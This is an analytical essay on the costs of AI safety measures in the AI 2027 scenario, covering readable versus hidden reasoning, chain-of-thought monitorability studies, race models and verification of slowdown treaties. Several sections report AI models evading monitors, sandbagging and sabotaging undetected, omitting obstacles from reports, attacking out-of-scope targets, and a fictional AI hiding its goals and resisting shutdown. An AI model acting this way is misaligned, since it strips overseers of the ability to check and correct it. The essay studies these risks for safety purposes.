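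A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most log₂(100,000) ≈ 16.6 bits, about as much as one of the numbers inside the model. But the model's layers pass each other vectors of several thousand such numbers. Neuralese feeds a whole vector back to the early layers. According to AI 2027, this could carry over 1,000 times more information than a token. AI 2027 compares a model without neuralese to a person with short-term memory loss who has to keep writing thoughts down to know what is going on.

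These figures describe how much a vector could hold, and a model might use only a small part of that. Much of research is also spent waiting for experiments, which a richer memory doesn't shorten. AI 2027 estimates the advantage in research speed at a factor of 3.5 at most, far less than 1,000.

Neuralese also makes training less efficient. Ordinarily, a model learning from an existing sentence can practise on every word at once, because all the words are already there. With neuralese, it needs the vector from each word before it can start on the next, so it must go through the sentence in order while much of the hardware sits idle. AI 2027, published in 2025, guessed that this was why no leading company had adopted neuralese. It forecast that the tradeoff would look much better by April 2027, because techniques would improve and a larger share of training would happen after pretraining,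 when the inefficiency matters less.

If the guess in *AI 2027* was right, companies did not have to choose safety over speed to get readable reasoning in 2025, because it was also the cheapest way to build a reasoning model. *AI 2027* says its story would be more hopeful if the first AIs to automate research still reasoned in faithful English, which amounts to hoping that this situation lasts until then. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Mikulik and colleagues, 2025) expressed a similar worry from the laboratories' side. It called readable reasoning a new and fragile opportunity, and asked developers to consider how their design decisions would affect it.

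### What safety training costs in reasoning ability

The best-documented tax comes from a different safety measure, training a model to refuse harmful requests. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) defines this tax as the drop in the model's score on reasoning tests, J(θ₀) − J(θ), where J(θ₀) is the score before safety training and J(θ) is the score afterwards. If the score stays the same or rises, the tax is zero.

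*Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured this difference in s1.1-32B, a model that other researchers had made by training an ordinary model to reason at length. Huang's team trained it further on 1,000 harmful questions with example answers, going through the set five times. They made one version with DirectRefusal, where each answer was a short, fixed thought followed by a refusal, and another with SafeChain, where each answer began with long reasoning. They then tested both versions on competition mathematics, general mathematics, graduate-level science and 1,000 new harmful prompts.

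| Model | Average reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.76% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.40% | 60.4% |
| With DirectRefusal added | 32.49% | 0.8% |
| With SafeChain added | 56.31% | 30.8% |

DirectRefusal made the model almost perfectly safe by this measure but lowered its reasoning accuracy by 30.91 percentage points, more than the 22.64 points it had gained from learning to reason. SafeChain lowered accuracy by 7.09 points and removed about half of the harmful answers. The safety training took only ten to fifteen minutes on eight chips, so the drawback was almost entirely lost capability.

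The results for two other models were more mixed. SafeChain lowered the science test score of a model derived from DeepSeek's R1 by only about one point, but harmful answers fell only from 50.7% to 42.1%. It lowered the score of a model called LIMO by about eight points, and harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%, so the developer would have lost capability without making the model safer.

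Huang and colleagues conclude that a trade-off between reasoning and safety seems unavoidable when a developer teaches reasoning first and safety second. The limit to this procedure matters because a thousand examples of cutting a thought short may well teach a model to think less about everything, and a company with more time would use a gentler method. SafeChain's creators had reported that it improved reasoning on some tests.

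Several later methods try to reduce the safety tax. Some build better examples of reasoning about safety, and one freezes the parts of the model that matter most for reasoning while safety training changes the rest. *SAVeR$^2$* describes a method that uses moderately difficult examples, with rewards that a program can check. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that earlier methods reduced the loss but left a slight one. The survey also defines the tax as something safety training "will inevitably" cause, which assumes what the experiments are supposed to test. The definition in *SAVeR$^2$* is more useful because it allows a tax of zero.

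These findings provide little evidence about Agent-4. Huang's team gives a request for the Spanish equivalent of the "f word" as an example of a harmful question, and counts a correct reply as a failure. Agent-4 would presumably refuse any question OpenBrain wanted it to refuse. The problem with Agent-4 is its goals, and nobody has measured how much capability would be lost by correcting them, because nobody has a reliable method for doing so. The refusal experiments do show that a hurried, low-effort safety measure can greatly reduce capability while a better one reduces it less, so a developer in a hurry may lose more capability than one with time to look for a better method.

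### What readable reasoning costs

Research on monitoring comes closer to the scenario. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan et al., OpenAI, December 2025) tests how well one AI can detect another's misbehaviour, with and without access to the other's reasoning. The score is the share of misbehaviour the monitor catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72, and one that flags every case scores zero.

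"Monitoring Monitorability", a paper from OpenAI, found that longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. It also found that a company could replace a large model that thinks briefly with a smaller model that thinks for longer. The smaller model does about as well and is easier to monitor, but uses more computing power overall. The paper calls this extra cost a monitorability tax. A company incurs it each time it runs the smaller model, so it can decide task by task whether to pay. The substitution doesn't work on the hardest tasks, which only the largest model thinking at full length can do. The research OpenBrain wants from its AIs is probably that hard.

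Guan's team did not find that reinforcement learning (training by reward) materially reduced monitorability at the scale of the time. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026), which uses the same score, argues that such training can produce readable reasoning even when no one aims for it. On this evidence, a developer could have kept training its models harder without losing the ability to read their reasoning, though developments since then have been less encouraging.

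Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future...*, reports that part of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses an architecture called a "looped Transformer". Such a model passes its numbers through the same block of layers several times before it writes anything, so some of its reasoning never appears as text. This is a limited form of neuralese. According to Kahn, studies have shown looped models matching ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. If so, a developer that rules out looping needs two to ten times as much computing power for the same result. Those studies concern looped models in general, so the reduction in Astra may be quite different. Still, the range includes AI 2027's factor of 3.5, which suggests that the scenario's figure is not absurdly large.

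Kahn mentions a second commercial attraction of hidden reasoning. It gives competitors less to copy when they train a smaller model on a larger one's outputs. But a company can avoid that problem by withholding the written reasoning from customers while still reading it internally, so the risk of copying is a poor reason to build an AI whose reasoning nobody can read.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, answered that the company had limited the looping to keep Astra's reasoning legible. Kokotajlo replied that other companies might go further, and asked Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard. New architectures do not always make reasoning much harder to follow. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) found that the model, which refines whole blocks of text at once, was about as easy to monitor as the ordinary Gemma model, although the researchers suspect that its reasoning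 is sometimes hidden.

Pachocki also said that he expected monitoring to become harder for reasons unrelated to architecture. A study he co-wrote, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Pachocki and colleagues, 2026), gives some of these reasons. It examined how much a model can do without writing its reasoning down and how well it can control what it writes. Models that were better at predicting text to begin with could do more without writing. So could models with certain changes of architecture, which means that looping and similar designs are less harmless than Pachocki's reply might suggest. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase control. The team calls both measures imperfect proxies for monitorability, but expects models to become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent. *Hillclimbing perplexity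 is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, December 2026) collects further evidence for the link between predicting text better and doing more without writing.

This makes it harder to keep models readable than it is in AI 2027, where OpenBrain knows which component makes its models unreadable and removes it. If models instead become less readable gradually as they get better at predicting text, there is no such component to remove, and a company that wants readable models may have to settle for a weaker base model. OpenBrain also uses a weaker base model when it goes back to Agent-2's pretraining for Safer-1, though the story doesn't present that as a safety measure.

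### How readable the latest models are

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* presented models' lack of control over their written reasoning as reassuring, since a model that can't shape its reasoning can't easily use it to mislead. About six months later, that reassurance no longer held. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports OpenAI's tests of how often models succeed in altering their reasoning on request. For reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking succeeded in 1.7% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and GPT-6 Astra in 60.9%.

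OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra on 3 September, acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. Astra is less likely to write down anything incriminating. When OpenAI's testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform without detection and could sometimes get away with sabotage. The full model card describes the decrease in monitorability as "substantial", as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Financial Express reports that some successful simulated attacks contained no written reasoning, only actions.

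OpenAI also gives reasons to worry less about these results. Most come from tests in which people instructed Astra to hide, and the company found no sign of coded messages in ordinary-looking text. It infers that evasion may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. That limit matters because a long plot would need a good deal of reasoning, but it matters less as models learn to do more reasoning without writing it down.

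According to OpenAI's summary, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading this kind of monitoring in some tests. It is also the first model OpenAI has released that meets the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. thezvi thinks that, at least for now, monitors can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape if they see the model's actions as well as its reasoning.

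Evidence from Astra suggests that a real developer that gave up speed for a model that reasons in English would get a weaker guarantee than OpenBrain gets from Safer-1. The developer would also need other measures, such as the paraphrasers and separate copies that OpenBrain uses, and each would slow it further.

Some of the loss of monitorability may be reversible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards a model when its reasoning carries information about its eventual answer. This improved monitorability in all three models tested, whose reasoning researchers had deliberately made harder to monitor. The method doesn't train the model against a monitor, so it avoids the danger of teaching the model to fool one. If it works on leading models and reduces their ability only slightly, keeping reasoning readable might require just one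 more training stage, which even a company in a race might accept.

### Whether safety pays for itself

Many people in the industry would say that talk of an alignment tax is misleading, because customers want models that do what they ask and don't cause accidents. OpenAI published good evidence for this in 2022. It had trained versions of GPT-3 to follow instructions, and people preferred the answers of one with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original with 175 billion. By that measure, alignment helped more than making the model over a hundred times larger, so the tax was strongly negative.

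Recent products fit the same pattern. OpenAI reports that Astra is more capable than Sol and less likely to lose data, make unauthorised transactions or obey malicious instructions hidden in a web page. Astra handles unsafe requests more safely while refusing fewer harmless ones. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) compared 32 models and found that the three safest were all reasoning models, which suggests that reasoning about a request can help a model judge whether to refuse it. But the models came from different makers, so the comparison can't show what any of them gave up to become safer.

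Other tests of Astra suggest the opposite. Financial Express also reports that Britain's AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated cybersecurity tasks to see whether it would attack third parties outside the scope of its assignment. Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol, often after noting the scope in its reasoning. The rate fell substantially when the testers stated explicitly that anything not listed was off limits, so a customer who gives careful instructions might never see the problem.

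Customers can reward only the safety they can observe, which is the main reason to doubt that the argument applies to AI 2027. Agent-4 does its work very well and hides its aims. In the race ending, Agent-5 probably satisfies its users more than any earlier product did. Customers would have paid more for either of them than for Safer-1, which is slower and whose written reasoning would alarm anyone who read it.

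No market is involved when the decision is made, because OpenBrain uses Agent-4 internally. OpenBrain is its own customer, and it wants fast research. Arguably, it should want trustworthy research too. The multiplier of 70 measures how fast Agent-4 makes progress, including progress towards a successor that will serve Agent-4. If we count only the research that brings OpenBrain closer to an AI it would want, Safer-1 may well be faster. The tax would then be negative in the scenario as well, and OpenBrain would gladly switch models if it knew what the reader knows. But the committee has only circumstantial evidence that anything is wrong. It sees the full drop from 70 to 20 and has to guess at the benefit.

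OpenAI's monitoring of Astra is a modest counterexample, since the company spends compute on a benefit that is hard to see. It monitors every use of Astra by outside customers that involves tools, "with significant compute cost". It began doing so after its agents attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026, when reading the agents' reasoning was one of the only ways investigators could piece together what had happened. OpenAI therefore had a visible accident to justify the monitoring, whereas Agent-4 takes care not to cause one.

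The commercial argument applies to one of the scenario's problems. Agent-3 sometimes fabricates data before its honesty training, and any company that relies on AI for research has a strong interest in stopping that, because false results waste expensive experiments. But the incentive is imperfect. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra although it was more likely than its predecessor to leave known obstacles out of its reports. The incentive also applies only to claims that somebody eventually checks, and Agent-3 is already honest about those after that training.

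## The lead over rivals and the incentive to cut safety

A developer that is ahead of its rivals can slow down for a while and still finish first. Its lead is usually measured in months. If DeepCent's best AI today is about as good as OpenBrain's best AI was two months ago, OpenBrain has a two-month lead. Whether OpenBrain can adopt a safety measure and stay ahead depends on the size of this lead and on how much the measure slows it down.

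### How the lead changes in each ending

In AI 2027, DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain in mid-2026. Stealing Agent-2 helps it catch up, and by August 2027 it is two months behind. DeepCent's AIs then give it an R&D progress multiplier of 10, while OpenBrain has 25. OpenBrain's multiplier was 10 in June, which matches the two-month gap.

| Date | OpenBrain | DeepCent | OpenBrain's lead |
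|---|---|---|---|
| August 2027, both endings | Multiplier of 25; 20% of the world's computing power for AI | Multiplier of 10; 10% of computing power | Two months |
| November 2027, race ending | Has Agent-5 | Wants a pause | Three months |
| December 2027, slowdown ending | 50% of computing power | 10% of computing power | None |
| February 2028, slowdown ending | Multiplier of 200 | Multiplier of 150 | Small but growing |

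In the race ending, OpenBrain's lead over DeepCent grows from two months in September to three in November. DeepCent therefore takes two months to make the progress OpenBrain had made in one. This fits the scenario's account of August, when DeepCent is progressing at half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has fewer chips.

If OpenBrain had frozen its AI in September and DeepCent had continued at half speed, DeepCent would have needed four months to catch up. In the slowdown ending, DeepCent catches up by December because OpenBrain also replaces Agent-4 with Safer-1. Safer-1's multiplier of 20 is lower than the one OpenBrain had in August, so the switch immediately uses up most of the lead. According to a note in AI 2027, OpenBrain doesn't regain the level of October's Agent-4 until Safer-2, in January. The safety work therefore delays OpenBrain by about three months, one month more than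 its lead.

OpenBrain recovers largely because of its merger with the other American companies in November, which raises its share of the world's computing power from 20% to 50%. It now has five times as much as DeepCent, up from twice as much. Brilliant researchers could once make up for a shortage of chips, but AIs now do all the research in both countries, so the side with more computing power pulls ahead.

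Sabotage also helps OpenBrain. In December, American cyberattacks and the precautions against them slow DeepCent by about 25%, and by February the slowdown reaches 40%. The precautions include testing each dataset many times in case somebody has poisoned it. AI 2027 attributes the renewed lead to computing power, but it does not estimate how OpenBrain would have done without the cyberattacks.

The scenario's figures are too rough for a more exact account. If DeepCent had continued at half speed, by February it would have been about where OpenBrain was in mid-September, with a multiplier of 50 to 70. In the story its multiplier is 150, despite the sabotage. AI 2027 describes its multipliers as highly uncertain, and its figures in months are best treated the same way.

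### What a leader can afford

The slowdown ending suggests that a developer can adopt a safety measure without falling behind if the delay is no longer than its lead, or if something else makes up the difference. OpenBrain's three-month delay is a month longer than its lead, and the government makes up the difference with other companies' chips and with cyberattacks. An agreement for DeepCent to slow down too could have done the same.

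Whether a developer can take a safety measure and stay ahead doesn't settle whether it should. The measure may be useless, and one that would lose the lead may still be worth taking if the alternative is an AI that kills everyone.

The condition is also hard to apply in advance. When the committee votes in October, nobody knows that the search for an alignment method will take three months, or that it will succeed. With a two-month lead, OpenBrain can be confident that it has time for a two-week test, but not for an open-ended search. A short lead therefore favours measures with a known end date, which is part of the appeal of the quick fixes in the race ending.

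Another problem is that the condition assumes the rival will overtake whenever it can. A rival that also fears building a dangerous AI might prefer to stay in second place, and then the leader could spend longer on safety than the length of its lead without being overtaken. How much longer depends on how bad the rival thinks losing the race would be compared with causing a disaster.

### A model of the race

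*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of this choice. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so each increase in safety lowers the score by the same amount. The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

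A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. The team doesn't care who wins if e is 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Suppose there are two teams, they know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by an amount Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the rival can overtake only by choosing safety below s − Δ. Its expected payoff from doing so is then just under s − Δ, because it wins the race but its AI works only with that probability. If the rival stays behind, the leader's AI works with probability s, and the rival's expected payoff is s(1 − e). The two options are equally good for the rival when

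s − Δ = s(1 − e), which simplifies to s = Δ/e.

The leader chooses s = Δ/e because, if it were any safer, the rival would gain by cutting its own safety and overtaking. If the lead Δ is at least e, the leader chooses complete safety.

For example, suppose the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 0.5. The leader chooses safety of 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. A rival would have to cut its safety to just under 0.2 to overtake, and it gets 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 by staying behind, so it has no reason to overtake. If enmity is only 0.25, the leader chooses safety of 0.8 and the chance of disaster falls to 20%. Doubling the lead instead would have the same effect.

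Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, generalise the model and find that the rival chooses safety of (1 − e) times the leader's, where e is the level of enmity. In the example with enmity of 0.5, the rival's safety is 0.2, which makes the two teams' scores equal. The leader can't add any safety without losing the race, so the rival limits the leader's safety even though it never wins. At the highest level of enmity, the rival takes no precautions.

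When teams know each other's capabilities, adding competitors raises the risk of disaster because the runner-up is likely to be closer to the leader. Suppose enmity is 1 and each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. With two teams, the average gap between the top two is a third, and Armstrong and colleagues' formula gives a 67% chance of disaster. With five teams, the average gap is a sixth and the chance is 83%.

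### Applying the model to OpenBrain and DeepCent

To use the model, we have to convert months into its units. Suppose complete safety would delay a developer by T months compared with no safety, and its lead is L months. Then Δ is L/T, and the leader spends sT = L/e months on safety. When enmity is 1, the leader spends exactly its lead, which matches the condition given above for when a developer can take a safety measure. When enmity is 0.5, the leader can spend twice its lead, because the rival would rather come second than win with a more dangerous AI.

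In the slowdown ending, the lead L is two months and the time T needed to align the AI turns out to be about three, so Δ is roughly 0.67. By this reckoning, OpenBrain could have maintained complete safety even without the merger if enmity had been 0.67 or less. If aligning the AI had taken ten months, Δ would have been 0.2, as in the worked example.

Choosing a value for enmity is difficult. In the derivation, the *rival's* enmity limits the leader, because the rival decides whether overtaking is worth the risk. Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, so the distinction doesn't affect their results, but it matters in the story. The White House thinks it has to continue or "catastrophically lose to China", which suggests that American enmity is close to 1. The enmity of China's General Secretary is harder to estimate. By November in the race ending, he fears that the United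 States will use advanced AI to change his regime, which would make an American victory very bad for him. But he is also frightened by evidence of misalignment and offers unprecedented concessions in exchange for a pause. If the United States, as the leader, estimated his enmity from its own, it would probably cut safety more than it needed to.

The race ending conflicts with the model in a more basic way. When OpenBrain's lead grows from two months to three, the model implies that OpenBrain should increase its safety by half, up to the maximum. Instead its leaders ask the President, "Why stop when we are winning?", and he agrees to continue. They treat the lead as something to increase, never as time they could use to improve safety. Armstrong and colleagues' model cannot represent this attitude, because its race has a single finish line and the margin of victory is worth nothing. In AI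 2027 a bigger margin could bring military dominance, so a company might want to extend its lead however large it already was.

The model also applies only to teams that know how safe they are. Each deliberately chooses a level of risk because the race makes the risk worth taking. Some of OpenBrain's leaders appear to do this, but others believe that the quick fixes have worked. If they think the chance of disaster is 5% when it is really 90%, they may keep going even without a rival, and a longer lead wouldn't help until somebody corrected the estimate.

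In the model only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. DeepCent's AI is dangerous in both endings although it comes second. Emery-Xu and colleagues consider this possibility by letting the loser's precautions affect the outcome too. Each side then bears the full cost of its own precautions, while part of the benefit depends on what the other side does, so each takes fewer. If the two sides' precautions matter equally, enmity is 1 and neither side knows its own capability, each chooses half as much safety as it would if only the winner's precautions counted. (This assumes that it wasn't already choosing complete safety.)

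A rival that is behind doesn't always take such risks. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a 2022 paper by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, models when countries use a technology before they have learned to make it safe. In the model, a country that is behind holds back unless it catches up, provided that the two sides are only moderately hostile or that the trailing country isn't very capable. DeepCent is highly capable and has caught up by December, so the model gives no reason to expect it to hold back. Emery-Xu and colleagues also describe a related model by Stafford and others in which a larger gap reduces risk when hostility is low but increases it when hostility is high. If that is right, OpenBrain can't assume that getting further ahead of a hostile rival makes the world safer.

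### What rivals know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues found, to their surprise, that the race becomes more dangerous when teams know more. In one example, two teams have an enmity of 1 and capabilities between 0 and 2. If neither team knows its own capability, both choose complete safety. Each has an even chance of winning, and the added risk from a small cut in safety offsets the better chance of winning. If each team knows only its own capability, the chance of disaster is a third, because a team that knows it is weak takes risks. If both teams know both capabilities, the chance is about 42%, because the leader cuts safety whenever the other team is close.

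This result depends on the better team always winning. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck, through a quantity they call decisiveness. When decisiveness is low, a team that is slightly behind might well win. With their formula, a team whose score is 0.2 higher wins 73% of the time if decisiveness is 5, and 98% if it is 20. In most cases more decisive races are more dangerous, because giving up a little safety raises a team's chance of winning by more.

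Luck also changes the effect of information. When two sides learn each other's capabilities, they may discover that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and compete harder. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness is high. In the case they plot, the threshold is a decisiveness of 6.

OpenBrain and DeepCent seem to be in the worst position on all these counts. They are close, and until August DeepCent has a spy who tells it about Agent-3 and the plans for Agent-4. The race is also probably decisive, because a better AI speeds up research on the next one, so a small advantage tends to grow.

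Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their model with the Cold War. In the late 1950s, the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, with hundreds of them by 1959. Khrushchev encouraged the belief by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The United States raced to close a gap that didn't exist, and in 1961 it learned that it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. In the space race, by contrast, the Americans gave their satellite programme low priority until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, then launched a satellite of their own within four months. Because these cases were chosen as illustrations, they don't test the model.

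OpenBrain's committee could also be wrong about the size of its lead, because "two months behind" is an American estimate of a secret Chinese project. If DeepCent were really four months behind, OpenBrain could have taken the full three-month delay and stayed ahead, and some members would have voted to continue because of a mistaken estimate.

### When cheaper safety leads to more risk

If safety measures take less time, the same lead should allow more safety. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, this always happens, because halving T doubles Δ. In a later model by Trager and four co-authors, making safety easier does not always reduce risk. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance* illustrates this with an imaginary breakthrough that lets companies align many of their AI systems with little loss of performance. Every company learns about it, but a few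 years later their systems are as risky as before.

When a breakthrough makes AI safer, companies can respond by moving faster, as people do when they drive faster because they are wearing seatbelts. This is called risk compensation. Seatbelts still save lives on balance, but companies have a stronger reason than drivers to speed up because they have competitors, and competition can cancel the benefit entirely. Modeling Cooperation adds that a breakthrough could even increase the total risk, though this requires restrictive assumptions and is unlikely in practice.

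The effect of a safety breakthrough depends on whether a company can still gain performance by taking more risk. A reckless company may already be getting as much performance as it can, in which case the breakthrough makes its systems safer. A moderately careful company has been giving up some performance for safety, and a small breakthrough may encourage it to take more risk. In this model, only large breakthroughs are sure to help when companies are already somewhat careful.

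In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain similarly uses part of what it gains from slowing down to adopt a riskier design. While DeepCent is level with it, OpenBrain uses its new alignment method to justify returning to unreadable reasoning with Safer-3.

The transfer of computing power is in effect a very large subsidy for one competitor. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) finds that subsidising the more safety-conscious developers doesn't reliably make a race safer unless those developers are much more careful than their competitors. After the vote to slow down, OpenBrain is probably much more careful than DeepCent. It is less clear that OpenBrain is more careful than the American companies whose chips it receives, since their leaders rate its safety record lower than OpenBrain does.

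The government's transfer of computing power to OpenBrain does not depend on OpenBrain being careful. In the race ending, the same transfer would have given Agent-4 more chips. Extra computing power makes it easier for OpenBrain to take a safety measure without losing its lead, but the company still has to decide to take it.

### How long real leads are, and when to spend them

Public releases are a poor guide to how far ahead a company is. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that could compete with OpenAI's o1, which had come out a month earlier. AI 2027 argues that the true gap was longer than a month, since OpenAI had probably been working on o1 for many months and would have had something about as good as R1 well before the release. The lead is harder to measure when companies keep their best models to themselves, as OpenBrain does with Agent-2.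 Outsiders comparing products could then think that two companies were level when one was several months ahead.

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) sorts safety strategies by how much time would be available to carry them out. He assumes that a leading company acting without much government help would have a lead of two to nine months. AI 2027 starts from a similar assumption, with OpenBrain three to nine months ahead of its competitors.

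| Plan | Who is willing to act | Time for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | About ten years |
| B | The US government, which secures a lead | One to three years |
| C | The leading AI company | Its own lead of two to nine months |
| D | A small team inside a company, with little support | Very little; the team has limited computing power |

The race ending resembles Plan D, since the company ignores its few alignment researchers. The slowdown ending begins as Plan C, at the short end of the range. The government's help then moves it towards Plan B, but provides months rather than the years Plan B would.

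Whether Plan C is enough depends on how long alignment takes, and AI 2027 assumes it takes about three months. Such a short time is more plausible because AIs do most of the work. With a multiplier of 20, they would do five years of human-pace algorithmic research in three months. But the multiplier measures research that makes AIs more capable. AI 2027 says in a note that Agent-3 is worse at alignment research, partly because it is harder to train an AI to do it well. If Safer-1 has the same weakness, OpenBrain gets less than five years' worth of alignment research from its three months.

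Help from AIs also affects when a company should use its lead. A month of safety work achieves more with a better AI researcher, so a company with a lead of only a few months might save that time until its AIs are very capable. By then, though, the AIs may also be too capable to control. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* discusses this choice for a company following Plan C. One natural time to pause is just before the company might lose the ability to control smarter AIs. The roadmap suggests that a company would probably do better to accept some risk of losing control earlier on, to have more time to make sure it can safely hand the work over to AIs.

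OpenBrain follows something like this advice by accident. It spends almost none of its lead on safety until it has Agent-4, whose discoveries then help the researchers. Kokotajlo now thinks Agent-4 would have resisted being shut down. If so, OpenBrain might have done better to spend the same two months in the summer on Agent-3, which was less useful but wasn't plotting against the company.

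## Rivalry between the United States and China, and agreements to slow down

If DeepCent slowed down as well, OpenBrain could spend three months on alignment without losing any of its lead. In AI 2027, China seeks a mutual slowdown agreement three times across the two endings and fails each time. Both endings include a treaty between the two governments, but only after superintelligent AIs have taken over most of the negotiating.

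### China's offers and the American replies

In August 2027, before the endings split, China approaches American diplomats about arms control. China has 10% of the world's computing power for AI, against 70% for all American companies together, and new export restrictions will probably widen the gap. American officials consider what a treaty might contain, such as a joint halt to research if evidence emerged of an AI going rogue, but they prefer to increase America's lead. They ask the Pentagon to plan attacks on Chinese datacentres as a last resort, while hawks in Beijing urge action against Taiwan, where TSMC makes more than 80% of American AI chips.

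Before the October vote, those who want to keep using Agent-4 tell the committee that slowing down would give up the lead unless the government sabotaged the Chinese project or negotiated a last-minute treaty, and that both seem unlikely. Yet China had asked for talks two months earlier, and in October it joins European leaders in demanding a pause. The committee has reason to be suspicious, since a pause helps whoever is behind. But it assumes DeepCent's pace is fixed, though nobody has tried to find out whether China would change it.

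In November of the race ending, China offers unprecedented concessions, which AI 2027 doesn't specify, in exchange for a pause. Most of the American public favours talks, but the President agrees with OpenBrain's leaders that there is no reason to stop while America is winning.

In December of the slowdown ending, the two countries' AIs are about equally capable, but OpenBrain has five times as much computing power. China fears that it will soon be too far behind to recover, so it wants both sides to slow down and is considering war if it can't get that. Diplomats discuss doing nothing, going to war, pausing AI development, merging the two projects, and setting up an international regulator like the one that inspects nuclear sites. Engineers on both sides have already been working on ways to enforce a deal. The governments end up doing nothing. According to AI 2027, the main problem is political,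 because neither government wants to appear to give in and neither trusts the technology to make sure the other complies. The United States instead tightens its export controls and requires all chips to carry tamper-resistant devices that report their location.

Two months later, Safer-3 gives the President three options: hold back and let China overtake, race to crush China, or make a deal that gives each side most of what it wants. He chooses to race, reasoning that China may not go to war, and that if it does, the two sides can probably reach a deal before anyone uses nuclear weapons. By then OpenBrain has the aligned Safer-2 and believes it knows how to align later models. This success at alignment has not made the government more interested in an agreement, and may have removed one of its reasons for wanting one.

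### What inspectors could detect

AI 2027 lists four ways for each country to check that the other is keeping to a deal.

| Method | What it could detect | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Spies, satellites and hacking | A large, coordinated training run | A run on a hidden server with very tight security |
| Switching chips off, with inspectors on site | Any use of the declared chips | Small secret datacentres |
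| Devices attached to chips that report what they compute | Forbidden work on registered chips | Work on unregistered chips, or on chips whose devices someone has corrupted |
| Lie detectors built with advanced AI | Officials who know about cheating and deny it | Cheating that the officials don't know about |

Switching off every datacentre is the easiest method to check and the most expensive. Each side would also assume that the other had kept a few secret datacentres running. A country that kept 5% of its computing power would do research about 5% as fast as before, making about 18 days' worth of progress in a year. That is tolerable for a while, but over many years the advantage would go to whichever country was better at smuggling chips.

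Devices on the chips avoid this problem because they let declared datacentres continue permitted work, so small secret sites fall behind. Each side would help design the devices, supervise their installation in the other's datacentres and inspect them regularly. The AIs in the story are confident that this would work, though the devices are still only a plan.

A late agreement is harder to police than an early one. In AI 2027, Agent-4 makes about a year of algorithmic progress every week. A secret site running at five percent of that pace would progress two and a half times as fast as human researchers working without AI, so a site that would have been harmless in 2025 could matter a great deal in late 2027. If a large declared site broke the agreement and inspectors took a month to notice, it would have made about four years of progress by then.

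Sceptics also argue that countries would refuse any monitoring that might leak trade secrets, according to AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, which itself argues that a slowdown is workable. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk in favour of a treaty, concedes that benign AI work is hard to tell from dangerous work. A ban on all large training runs would be easier to check than a rule about what companies may train, but it would prevent more harmless work.

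None of these methods can establish whether the AI running on a chip is aligned. In the slowdown ending, American diplomats at a June 2028 summit tell the Chinese that DeepCent-2 is probably misaligned and offer to prove it if they can examine the model. China's leaders suspect a trick, but agree to run a set of American tests in their own datacentres, using older models. The results indicate that DeepCent-2 is aligned. The Americans then ask how long DeepCent-2 has been in charge of security at those datacentres, implying that it could have tampered with the tests, and the two sides make no further progress on the question.

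The treaties in both endings rely instead on Consensus-1, the jointly designed AI. Each country gradually replaces its old chips with ones that run only Consensus-1. If a country breaks the agreement after replacing 30% of its chips, it has to fight that 30% of its own infrastructure along with everything its rival has. The arrangement doesn't depend on goodwill, but it needs a reliable way to bind an AI to a treaty. Finding one is a form of the alignment problem, which a slowdown was supposed to allow time to solve.

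### A prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a situation in which everyone may be safer if all slow down together, but any company or country that slows down alone risks falling behind. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and end up worse off than if both had slowed down. In an assurance game, each side races if it expects the other to race, but prefers to slow down if it is sure the other will too.

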